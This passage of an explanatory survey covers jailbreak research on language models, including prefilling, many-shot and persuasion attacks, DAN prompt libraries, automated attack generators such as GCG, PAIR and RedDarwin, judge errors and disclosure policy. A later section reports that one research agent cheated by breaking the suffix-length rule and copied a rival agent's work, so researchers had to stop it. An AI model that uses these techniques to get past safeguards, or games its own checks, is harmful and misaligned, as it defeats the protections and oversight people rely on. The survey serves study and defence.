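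To check whether safety training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues fed both versions of each model the same harmful replies and compared their predictions at every position *k*:

*D*(*k*) = KL( π_safe(· | *x*, *y*₁…*y*ₖ₋₁) ‖ π_original(· | *x*, *y*₁…*y*ₖ₋₁) ).

Here *x* is the request, *y*₁…*y*ₖ₋₁ are the tokens of the reply so far, and each π gives a probability for every possible next token. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two versions give the same probabilities and grows as they differ. It was high over the first few tokens and far lower after that, so once a harmful reply is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as the original would.

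Qi and colleagues blame the training examples. People who write example replies for training do not write ones that start to help with a crime and then refuse, and a model that always refuses at once never produces such replies for raters to mark down. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that training a model token by token concentrates the corrections at the start of the reply.

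This leaves models open to prefilling, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply and the model continues it. When Qi and colleagues tested this, the success rate rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more of a harmful answer. A customer of the bicycle company can't do this, because the company's code decides what goes into the context window. Someone with the API key can do it if the provider lets developers supply the start of a reply. Anyone running open weights on their own machine can always do it.

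Those results come from models released in 2023 and 2024, and newer open-weights models have the same weakness. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 50 of them with 23 kinds of opening, each in five variants. The 179 requests mostly concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On recent large models, the best kind of opening usually worked on 74% to over 90% of requests. An attacker who could try every opening succeeded on nearly every request with almost every model. The most resistant model, a reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, still complied with 75%. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones.

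The researchers also tried each request the same number of times, 115, without writing any opening. DeepSeek-R1 still gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests, so repeated attempts alone explain much of the success against that model. Most of the other recent large models refused far more consistently until the researchers supplied the opening.

Some methods make refusals less dependent on how the reply opens. Qi and colleagues trained a model on replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made it more resistant to several attacks. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes a method that needs no retraining. In one test, a model's refusal rate fell to between 0 and 15% as the supplied text grew to 2,500 tokens. When the researchers repeated the marker that opens the assistant's turn, refusals returned to at least 90%. The model could still recognise the text as harmful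 when the marker prompted it to start afresh. But *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes safety training in current models as acting almost exclusively on the first few tokens. It proposes training the model to assess the request and record a decision before it answers.

Closed models have a further protection, since an output classifier can stop a harmful reply however it began.

### Planted examples and gradual escalation

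An attacker can also show the model what to do instead of telling it. Language models pick up patterns from examples in the context window, which is why a few translated sentences are often enough to get more translations. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and puts the real question at the end. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) credits Anil and colleagues with finding that the effect follows a power law:

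−log *P*(harmful reply) ≈ *C* · *n*^(−*a*),

where *n* is the number of examples, and *C* and *a* are positive constants that depend on the model and the kind of request. If *a* were 0.5, four times as many examples would halve the left-hand side, which means a more probable harmful reply. The 2025 paper found the same pattern in a small version of Llama 3.1.

Rylan Schaeffer, who worked on the original research, writes that further safety training increased the number of examples an attacker needed but did not change the shape of the curve. Modifying the prompt worked better, in one case cutting the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. In *PANDAS* (2025), however, which mostly tested models with 8 billion parameters, success did not rise consistently with the number of examples, perhaps because small models make poorer use of long inputs.

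Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, treat each planted example as a piece of evidence. They imagine the model as having a safe mode and a harmful mode. Safety training makes the harmful mode unlikely, with a starting probability λ, but not impossible. If each harmful example adds the same amount of evidence α, then after *k* examples

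*P*(harmful mode) = σ( log(λ / (1 − λ)) + *k*α ),

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns the total back into a probability. Take λ = 0.01 and α = 0.5, numbers chosen only for illustration. The probability is 1% with no examples, about 7% with four, 36% with eight and 80% with twelve. Examples of refusals count as evidence in the other direction.

Their tests on 2026 models gave roughly similar results. With planted text, the success rate on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 11% with no examples to 29% with four and 47% with twelve. When only two of eight examples were harmful, the rate was 12%, about the same as with no examples. The researchers also reworded the examples, and heavier rewording raised the success rate too, so the number of examples does not explain the whole rise.

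An attacker can also spread the examples over several messages. On a smaller model, eight planted texts succeeded 53% of the time in a single prompt and 47% when the researchers spread them over several turns. This may help explain why gradual escalation works. In this attack, the attacker starts with an innocent topic and moves towards the forbidden one in small steps, so the conversation is full of the model's own helpful answers by the time the attacker asks the harmful question. Crescendo is the best-known attack of this kind, and its inventors reported a success rate of more than 70%, according to Shida and colleagues. Each message looks harmless by itself, so a classifier that reads only the latest one, like the bicycle company's, is likely to miss the attack.

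### The Wharton persuasion study

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether persuasion tactics that work on people also work on models. The Wharton team included the psychologist Robert Cialdini and took seven principles of persuasion from his book *Influence*. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six regulated substances. For each principle, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt of similar length and tone. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt, for a total of 126,000.

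| Principle | What the persuasive prompt used | Compliance, control | Compliance, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An easier request of the same kind, already answered | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | A family tie or other shared identity | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | A claim that others do the same | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | A famous expert as the person asking | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | Time pressure | 54% | 63% |
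| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour to the model | 24% | 31% |

Overall, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Commitment, the principle closest to gradual escalation, had the largest effect. The researchers warn against reading the table as a ranking, because each principle's effect depended a lot on how they phrased it.

The researchers picked substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, since persuasion could not show an effect otherwise. The 35% is therefore not an estimate of how often these models explain how to make drugs. All three models are also their makers' smaller, cheaper ones. The difference between the paired prompts is more informative. It was positive for all 21 combinations of model and principle, and statistically significant for 19.

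The team's preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), found a larger effect on GPT-4o mini, which doesn't reason before it answers. Compliance rose from 33% to 72%. The newer models do reason first, and their reasoning sometimes included remarks that the user was flattering them. This suggests that reasoning helps, although the earlier study also included an easier request, for an insult.

Meincke and colleagues suggest, but do not claim to know, that persuasion works because models learn from human text how people respond to experts, relatives and favours, and developers then reward models for being polite and cooperative. This seems very similar to competing objectives, although exploiting them here did not require a cleverly designed prompt.

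### DAN and the prompt libraries

Many of these pressures appear together in the "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompt, which tells the model to play a character who has no rules. Some versions give the character a stock of points and deduct some for every refusal. Wei and colleagues see DAN as another example of competing objectives, because the prompt contains many instructions on how to play the part and requires the model to begin each answer with the character's name.

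Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, traced how such prompts spread. They collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two existing datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' own labels.

Most of the people sharing jailbreaks were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted one, 79% did so only once, but 28 continued posting them for more than 100 days. The most active account refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days, moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard as those appeared.

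The researchers grouped the prompts by how few edits would turn one into another. This gave 131 families, most of them small and short-lived. The oldest large family is DAN, which they first saw on Reddit on 8 January 2023. A month later, variants had reached other forums and Discord, and new ones stopped appearing after October. A later family combined DAN's role play with other tricks, such as pretending that the user had switched on a "developer mode". Its prompts were about twice as long, though length was a poor predictor of success.

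Users kept some shared prompts out of public view. One family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, and its users had asked each other not to post it publicly, to avoid detection.

Prompt libraries made jailbreaks easier to copy. JailbreakChat, a jailbreak site where users voted on which prompts worked, had 79 prompts when it stopped updating in May 2023. FlowGPT, a general site for sharing prompts, had 405 jailbreaks among its 8,754 prompts. From September 2023, websites supplied about three-quarters of the new jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues found. Some users offered a jailbreak and a model together as a service, so visitors did not need to copy the text.

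Researchers also collected jailbreak prompts, and Shen and colleagues released their collection. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) sorted existing prompts by strategy and studied how 92 people with different backgrounds wrote new ones. More recently, many jailbreakers have simply posted their prompts on the social network X.

To see how well the shared prompts worked, Shen and colleagues chose five from each of the 11 largest families. They combined these with 30 questions on each of 13 forbidden subjects and asked everything five times:

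13 × 30 × 5 × 11 × 5 = 107,250 samples.

GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak and 69% with one, on average. The 41% is high because OpenAI's rules at the time covered subjects such as political lobbying, which the model hardly ever refused to discuss. For illegal activity, the rate rose from 5% to 52%, and the best prompt got an answer every time. Five prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for over 240 days.

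Old jailbreak prompts remain useful to attackers as long as companies release models that are still vulnerable to them. In early 2025, Fortune reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek-R1, and all 50 had worked.

### Prompts and techniques

Prompt libraries store specific texts, many of which share a technique, such as having the model pretend to be in a developer mode. A provider can block a text it has seen, but an attacker can use the same technique in new words.

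Shen and colleagues found that after OpenAI released a new version of GPT-3.5 on 6 November 2023, the average success rate of the prompts from the large families fell from 69% to 10%. The new version refused even to add one and one when the question came with a blocked prompt, so it had probably learned to recognise the prompts rather than the harm in the questions. When the researchers then put typing errors into 10% of the words, the success rate of the best prompt, which had dropped to 48%, rose to 86%. Improving a blocked prompt's success rate usually took fewer than ten attempts, and programs can now do the rewriting.

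A provider can also train against a whole technique. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play jailbreak that Wei and colleagues tried, including one from JailbreakChat that worked on GPT-4 for 75% of the requests. But Claude also refused a harmless question asked inside the role play, and it remained vulnerable to other techniques.

FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weights model, looks like a counterexample to this account, on which old prompts should stop working and only techniques should last. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every direct harmful request about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The testers then tried a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on every request after about 15 minutes of effort. Two attacks that the testers developed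 themselves, a false claim of authority and a prefilled safety assessment, each worked 99.6% of the time.

The public prompt is written as if the model were in an unrestricted developer test mode. Versions of this idea were circulating in February 2023, so the technique was more than three years old. DeepSeek could have trained the new model to refuse the technique, or at least that exact prompt. The testers conclude that any update DeepSeek may have made to the model's safeguards did not address this publicly known jailbreak.

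So the distinction still holds, but it describes what a provider can do, not what it will do. A prompt stays useful until somebody blocks it, and whether the provider can block it depends on where the model runs. The testers used DeepSeek's own API, where the company could still add a classifier that recognises the prompt. Nobody can patch the downloaded copies, so the prompt will work on them for as long as people use them.

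Other companies have made public techniques much less useful. In July 2026, FAR.AI attacked four closed models with techniques from a pool of 67. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, it found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol at an estimated cost below $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both failed. Someone willing to spend more may succeed. A few days later, Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper mentioned a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

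### Whether to publish

People who post jailbreaks often say that publicity makes companies fix them. DAN's history gives this some support, since its prompts circulated openly for months before OpenAI's update stopped most of them. Publication also lets customers and governments see how well a product's safeguards work, which its maker has little reason to advertise. Researchers can also study a public prompt and train classifiers on it.

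The argument against publishing jailbreaks is that it gives attacks to people who could not have written them. For example, a stranger's post gave anyone with access to DeepSeek-V4-Pro a complete bypass. The publicity did not get the prompt blocked in the next model or in downloaded copies of the old one. Some people looking for such prompts are dangerous. Gleave and Barton-Cooper cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help them repair weapons and plan attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks.

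Many researchers publish their techniques but withhold some of the prompts. Wei and colleagues told OpenAI and Anthropic about their results before publication, and their paper explains the ideas behind their attacks but omits the text of the strongest ones. An attacker can reconstruct a prompt from a description of the technique, but this takes more skill and time than copying one.

In July 2026, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker known for posting working prompts for new models, claimed to have a universal technique but withheld it. Pliny also commented on "model bans"; a month earlier, the US government had taken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline over a reported bypass. Concern about jailbreaking has escalated since then, according to Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards*. A jailbreaker who values open access to models now has to consider that publishing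 a technique may get a model withdrawn for everyone. Withholding it avoids that risk and keeps the technique from criminals, but outsiders then can't check whether it exists or works as described.

Instead of publishing a jailbreak, a researcher can report it privately to the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes called bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Gleave and Barton-Cooper object to the programmes' terms. Researchers have to be accepted and then sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's terms, participants need the company's consent to discuss even jailbreaks it has fixed. It is unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the others. The company also grades each report by criteria the researcher cannot see.

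Some developers may have no proper route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, exclude them from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google argues that such programmes are the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Gleave and Barton-Cooper respond that a few examples are sometimes enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. They also suspect that companies fear lawsuits, because a plaintiff could later use a report to show that the developer knew of the danger.

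Gleave and Barton-Cooper have both reported jailbreaks themselves and are describing a system that has frustrated them, but most of the restrictions they object to are in the companies' published terms. As an example of a better arrangement, they cite the channel Anthropic opened after the Fable 5 episode for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone may use it without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The channel pays nothing and does not cover biological or chemical weapons. They attribute the difference in treatment to government pressure, not to how dangerous the subjects are relative to each other.

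They want agreements that keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They also want researchers to be free to inform governments and other affected companies. In the longer run, they propose an independent clearing house that would receive reports, grade them, alert every affected company at once and pay the finder. The CERT Coordination Center has done something similar for software security since 1988, passing reports of flaws to the companies concerned and publishing advisories once there is a fix. In July 2026 researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process, though it depends on companies choosing to take part.

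A temporary embargo works well for closed models because the developer gets time to retrain a classifier before the researcher gets credit and the public learns what went wrong. With open-weight models, an embargo protects only those not yet released. FAR.AI reports flaws to developers when they can patch them, and shares unpatched or unpatchable flaws with the wider community. In its account of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it described the public jailbreak in one sentence and did not print it, though the text had been on social media since the time of an older model.

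## Automated generation of jailbreaks

Rewording a blocked prompt until it works again is repetitive, so researchers soon wrote programs to do it. An automated attack is a program, often itself a language model, that generates and tests jailbreaks in a loop. A proposer writes a candidate prompt, the target (the model under attack) replies, and a judge decides whether the reply counts as a success. If it doesn't, the proposer tries again until a prompt works or the budget runs out.

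Suppose an attacker wants the example assistant to reveal the lowest price the bicycle company will accept for a display bike. The proposer could be a language model that writes messages from imaginary customers, and the judge could be a few lines of code that look for a price in each reply. Nobody has to read the messages, so the program can run all night.

Automated attacks differ in the proposer's access to the target. With white-box access, the proposer can use the target's gradients to work out which changes to the prompt would help, while with black-box access it has only the target's replies and the judge's scores. Attacks also differ in whether the proposer learns from earlier attempts. Some proposers start afresh on every try, while others keep past attempts in their context window or build a library of attacks that worked. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and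 changes the proposer's weights during the attack.

### Gradient search

Wei and colleagues had found that asking a model to begin its reply with a phrase of agreement sometimes works. In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, had a program search for text that would make such an opening likely. It adds a suffix of about 20 tokens to a harmful request and changes those tokens to minimise

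*L*(*x*) = −log *p*(*y** | *x*),

where *x* is the request with its suffix, *y** is an opening that agrees to the request, and *p* is the probability the model gives to that opening. The rest of the reply doesn't enter the formula. The researchers relied on the model to carry on once it had agreed, which it usually did.

There are far too many possible suffixes to test them all, so the search, called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses gradients to shortlist promising replacements for each token. It then tests a random selection of them, keeps the best and repeats. It can also add up the losses for several requests and models to find one suffix that works on all of them. A suffix optimised on 25 requests worked on 98% of 100 new ones with Vicuna-7B, a small open-weights chatbot, and on 84% with Llama-2.

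The suffixes also worked on closed models, whose gradients the researchers could not see. They tried several suffixes on each of 388 harmful requests and counted a request as a success if any suffix worked. Success rates were 87% for GPT-3.5, 66% for Google's PaLM-2, 47% for GPT-4 and 2% for Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's models were especially vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies.

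Later tests found much weaker transfer. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested such suffixes on 13 open models, with inconsistent results. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) used GCG for a related attack, prompt injection. Suffixes that had worked on one small Qwen model succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models, but less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The suffixes also look like gibberish, so a filter that blocks very improbable text can catch them. Gradient search remains useful to anyone who can download the target's weights, but most later attacks on closed models use readable prompts.

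### PAIR, TAP and fuzzing

A second language model can write jailbreak prompts. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), in which researchers give an attacker model a forbidden request and some persuasion strategies. The attacker writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge scores the reply. The prompt, reply and score then go into the attacker's context window so that it can write a better prompt. The target sees only the latest prompt.

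PAIR was limited to 90 tries per request, compared with about 256,000 for GCG. It succeeded on 73% of requests with Gemini Pro and 48% with GPT-4, where each success took about 24 tries on average. Its success rate was only 4% with Llama-2 and zero with Claude 2.

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) added two steps to this method in *Tree of Attacks* and called the result TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning). The attacker writes several variations of each prompt instead of one (branching), and an evaluator model discards the weakest before they reach the target (pruning). These steps raised the success rate on GPT-4o from 78% to 94% with 60% fewer queries. On GPT-4 Turbo, the rate fell from 84% to 48% when the researchers removed the branching. Removing the pruning lowered the success rate less but nearly doubled the number of queries.

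Fuzzing comes from software testing, where engineers feed a program large numbers of altered inputs to see what makes it crash. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GPTFUZZER*, applied it to jailbreaks. Their program starts with templates that people had written and posted online, each with a gap for the forbidden question. It picks a template, has a language model alter it, tests the result and adds it to the pool if it works. One of the rules they tried for picking a template gives each a score:

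score = *r̄* + *c* √(2 ln *N* / (*n* + 1)),

where *r̄* is the template's average success so far, *n* is how often the program has picked it, *N* is the number of rounds so far and *c* is a constant. The first term favours templates that have worked and the second favours those it has rarely tried. The program succeeded more than 90% of the time against ChatGPT and Llama-2, even when it started from templates that had failed.

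### The arithmetic of repetition

Automation also makes it cheap to repeat an attack that usually fails. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, then the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts therefore gives little protection against a program that can keep trying.

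Real tries are not independent, mainly because some requests are much harder than others. Suppose *p* is 0.02 for half of the requests and zero for the rest. The average is still 0.01, but a hundred tries now succeed on only 43% of requests, and more tries can't raise that above 50%. Successive tries also resemble each other when the same model writes them, so if one prompt fails, the next is more likely to fail too.

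Repeated tries can succeed on far fewer requests than the success rate of a single try suggests. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, a single try succeeded on 7.5% of requests, and 120 tries succeeded on 49%. If every try had an independent 7.5% chance of success, 120 tries would have succeeded on more than 99.9%.

An attacker can improve on independent attempts by learning from failures, as PAIR and TAP try to do. The provider can also learn from the failed attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of judges, left out closed models partly because sending them harmful requests often got the researchers' accounts suspended. The bicycle company's gateway counts each account's recent requests, so it could cut off a program that asks about the same display bike a hundred times.

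### Reasoning models as attackers

In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver used little more than a system prompt, whereas PAIR needed a carefully designed loop around the attacker. They told four reasoning models, which plan in private before they answer, to get forbidden information out of nine other models in ten-turn conversations that each began with a greeting. The 70 forbidden requests covered subjects such as poisons and cybercrime. Three language models scored every reply from 0 to 5, and a 5 was meant only for replies detailed enough for a layperson to follow.

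The paper reports an overall success rate of 97%, but it counts a request as a success if any attacker got the top score of 5 from any target, so the rate is partly the result of repeated attempts across 36 pairings. The results for individual targets are more informative. At least one attacker got a top-scoring answer from DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of the requests, compared with 61% for GPT-4o and 3% for Claude 4 Sonnet. When the researchers put the requests to the targets directly, no model gave top-scoring answers to more than about 4% of them, so the conversations clearly made a difference.

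The attackers' success rates varied just as much. DeepSeek-R1 got a response with the top score from at least one target on 90% of the requests, and Qwen3 235B did so on 13%. Qwen3 often included its plan in its messages to the target, and it sometimes mistook its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

### Attacks that rewrite themselves

These attackers retain nothing after a conversation ends. Three projects from 2026 let an attack improve with experience, each by changing a different part of the attack.

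*Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that develop better algorithms for finding jailbreaks, rather than writing jailbreaks themselves. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a library of 33 published methods, mostly descendants of GCG, along with their results and a program for scoring new methods. The agent read the results, wrote a new search method and tested it on a computing cluster, repeating this cycle 100 times per run.

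The first target was gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weights safety classifier from OpenAI. The best new method got it to let through 80% of 40 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with 48% for the best existing method. A full jailbreak would also require the model behind the classifier to answer. In a second test, the agent developed methods on three small models and an unrelated task. The researchers then used them for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist it, and succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 82% for the best older method after automatic tuning.

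These methods all need gradients, so they don't work directly on closed models. The researchers found little fundamentally new in the algorithms, which mostly combined and tuned published ideas.

Red-TTT needs only replies from the target. It uses a small open-weights model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the attacker. For each forbidden request, the attacker writes a group of prompts, scores the replies and adjusts a small set of added weights before writing the next group. Because one success is enough, Red-TTT concentrates on the few best prompts, whereas ordinary training of this kind would reinforce every prompt that did better than average. It discards what it has learned before the next request.

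Hu and colleagues compared this with the same attacker making the same number of tries (120 per request) without learning. Learning raised the success rate from 55.9% to 72.4%, averaged over four targets and three starting methods. The gain was between 9 and 23 percentage points in every combination. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the newest target, the average rose from 47% to 64%. PAIR and TAP did much worse than simple repetition, averaging about 14% and 15%, perhaps because a small model is not good at working out what to try next from a record of failures.

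*RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu et al., 2026) converted 47 published attacks into programs that an AI agent can run and edit. The agent revises an attack, combines two of them or invents one, tests the result on four models, and keeps it if it beats the attacks it came from. Revision improved 44 of the 47 and raised their average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%. One attack, which hides words behind emoji, rose from 0.5% to 60.5%. A provider that has blocked an old attack may therefore still be vulnerable to new versions of the same idea.

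The researchers then let an agent choose and adapt attacks from the enlarged library, with ten tries for each of 50 harmful requests. It succeeded on 100% of the requests against GPT-5.6 Sol, 92% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another GPT-5.6 model was one of the four used for development, which may have helped the agent against Sol.

This is consistent with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol within its budget. FAR.AI was looking for a single technique, whereas Ma and colleagues' agent could use a different attack for each request, and the requests came from a general set of harmful questions.

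The table compares the main automated attacks by what the proposer sees and what changes as it learns.

| Attack | What the proposer sees | What changes between tries |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gradients of an open-weights model | The suffix |
| PAIR and TAP | Replies and scores | The record of attempts in the attacker's context window |
| GPTFuzzer | Whether each prompt worked | The pool of templates |
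| Claudini | Gradients, and the results of earlier algorithms | The search algorithm |
| Red-TTT | Replies and scores | The attacker's weights |
| RedDarwin | Full records of successes and failures | The library of attack programs |

### What the judge counts as a success

All of these success rates depend on the judge, and judges make many mistakes. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes the very simple judge that came with Zou and colleagues' attack. It searched the reply for a list of phrases typical of refusals and counted a success if it found none, so a nonsensical reply would pass if it contained none of those phrases.

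Most researchers now use a language model or a trained classifier as the judge instead. A judge's precision is the share of the replies it marks as successes that really are, and its recall is the share of real successes that it marks. *JailMeter* (2026) compared eight methods of judging and found one with a recall of 99% but a precision of only 29%, because it accepted almost any reply that sounded agreeable. If a judge with that precision accepts 80 out of 100 replies, only about 23 are real successes.

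Judges can also miss successful jailbreaks. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested four judges on 596 replies that people had labelled. The trained classifier caught 97% of the harmful replies but also flagged some harmless ones. The other three, all general language models, flagged fewer harmless replies but caught 6% to 65% of the harmful ones. Adding one sentence of refusal before a harmful reply changed these three models' verdicts in 39% to 88% of cases.

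These errors can reverse a comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives the example of an attack on two Claude models. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, so Haiku no longer looked like the safer model.

Repetition makes false positives much worse. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless replies, and an attack continues until the judge accepts something. Within 100 tries, the attack would appear to succeed 63% of the time against a model that never said anything harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this effect in practice. People checked 6,642 replies that one automated judge had marked as harmful, and they agreed with the judge on only 22% of them. Attacks that made very many tries benefited most from such errors.

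The study also reports that four other judges did little better than chance. This probably understates how accurate judges usually are, because the sample left out everything the first judge had marked as safe, including obvious refusals, which are easy to classify.

An attack that learns from a judge's scores may learn to fool the judge. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which describes such an attack, estimates that even the best of three candidate judges accepted about 12% of harmless conversations as successful attacks. Hu and colleagues faced the same problem because Red-TTT learned from the classifier that later graded it, so they had a different model score the replies again. Red-TTT still scored highest. Ma and colleagues counted only replies that received the highest of five possible scores, and checked a sample against human ratings.

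Better judges tend to apply several narrow criteria instead of one broad one. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that two of the best split the evaluation into parts. One of them, StrongREJECT, first checks whether the model refused, then rates how specific and convincing the answer is. But a convincing answer can still be wrong. If the example assistant names a lowest price, it may have made up the number, and the attacker's judge has no way to check.

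### Whether jailbroken answers are accurate

A jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) reported that jailbreaks which get past safety training tend to reduce the model's abilities. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures the loss as a share of the model's normal accuracy:

tax = (*A*₀ − *A*ⱼ) / *A*₀,

where *A*₀ is the accuracy without safeguards or a jailbreak, and *A*ⱼ is the accuracy when the jailbreak works. A model that normally gets 60% of questions right and gets 40% right when jailbroken pays a tax of a third.

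Jailbreaking can make a model's answers less accurate, but this "jailbreak tax" is much smaller for more capable models, so it may limit the danger less than early results suggested. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a paper from Anthropic, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, mostly with multiple-choice biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, set to think for as long as possible, lost 7.7%. Most of the jailbreaks disguise the question in a cipher, which Haiku often couldn't decode. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack on safety classifiers, caused hardly any loss.

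The researchers tried ten ways of asking each question, as a determined attacker would, and reported the best result, which makes the loss smaller. The loss was nearly twice as large on questions that require a lot of reasoning as on those that mostly test recall. In a preliminary test on a task with several steps, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40%. A jailbroken model may therefore answer a single factual question accurately but make a series of mistakes on a long project.

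Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not assume, when arguing that a model is safe, that jailbreaks will make it less capable. Anthropic would have benefited from the opposite finding, which makes this one more credible. However, the questions are proxies for harmful tasks, and high scores on them don't prove that a jailbroken model could guide someone through dangerous laboratory work.

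### How much skill automation replaces

Mehrotra and colleagues write that anyone can use automated attacks without understanding language models. Hagendorff and colleagues say that reasoning models make jailbreaking cheap and accessible to non-experts. An attack like theirs seems easy to run, because the user only has to instruct the model and wait.

But the experiment didn't test whether non-experts could jailbreak models this way. The researchers wrote the attackers' system prompt, which included a list of persuasive strategies. They report that the attackers mostly used tactics from the prompt and showed little additional creativity. Most of the expertise therefore came from the researchers.

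The 2026 projects drew on far more expert work. When the Claudini researchers replaced the library of 33 methods with GCG alone, the agent's best loss worsened from 0.12 to 2.12, even though it still had internet access. People also had to supervise the agents. In one run, the agent began to cheat by lengthening the suffix beyond the limit and searching for lucky random starting points. In another, it copied solutions from a competing agent on the same computers, and the researchers had to stop it and return to an earlier point. Red-TTT was also sensitive to changes in its design. In one setting it succeeded on 66% of requests, but most changes to a single part of the design lowered that to between 46% and 56%. Plain repetition succeeded on 49%.

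This matters less to attackers once someone has built the tool. Both projects released their code, so people can run the programs without being able to write them, just as they could copy a jailbreak from a prompt library. Choosing a suitable tool and getting it to work on a new target still takes some knowledge, but much less than inventing one.

Automating a jailbreak does little to help users judge whether the answer is correct. A chemist may notice a wrong step in a jailbroken reply, but a novice probably won't, and an automated judge that accepts confident but wrong answers will make the novice more certain of them. Automated attacks may therefore most benefit people who already know the subject and lack only the skill to get past the safeguards.

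Capable models can now supply some of that skill themselves. Ma and colleagues gave two coding agents 20 harmful requests and ten tries to get Gemini 3.8 Flash to comply with each. Without a library of attacks, Kimi-Code succeeded on 25% of the requests and Grok-Build on 30%. Kimi-Code's success rate rose to 50% with the original 47 attacks and 75% when the evolved ones were added. Grok-Build's rose to 50% with the full library.

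## How resistance to jailbreaks is measured and improved

Most tests summarise a model's resistance to jailbreaks in one number, the attack success rate:

attack success rate = attacks judged successful / attacks made.

Suppose the bicycle company hires 20 testers to try to make the example assistant reveal the company's lowest price for a display bike. Each tester sends 50 messages, and five testers succeed once each. The attack success rate is 0.5% per message and 25% per tester. Even the lower rate isn't very reassuring, because one success reveals the price.

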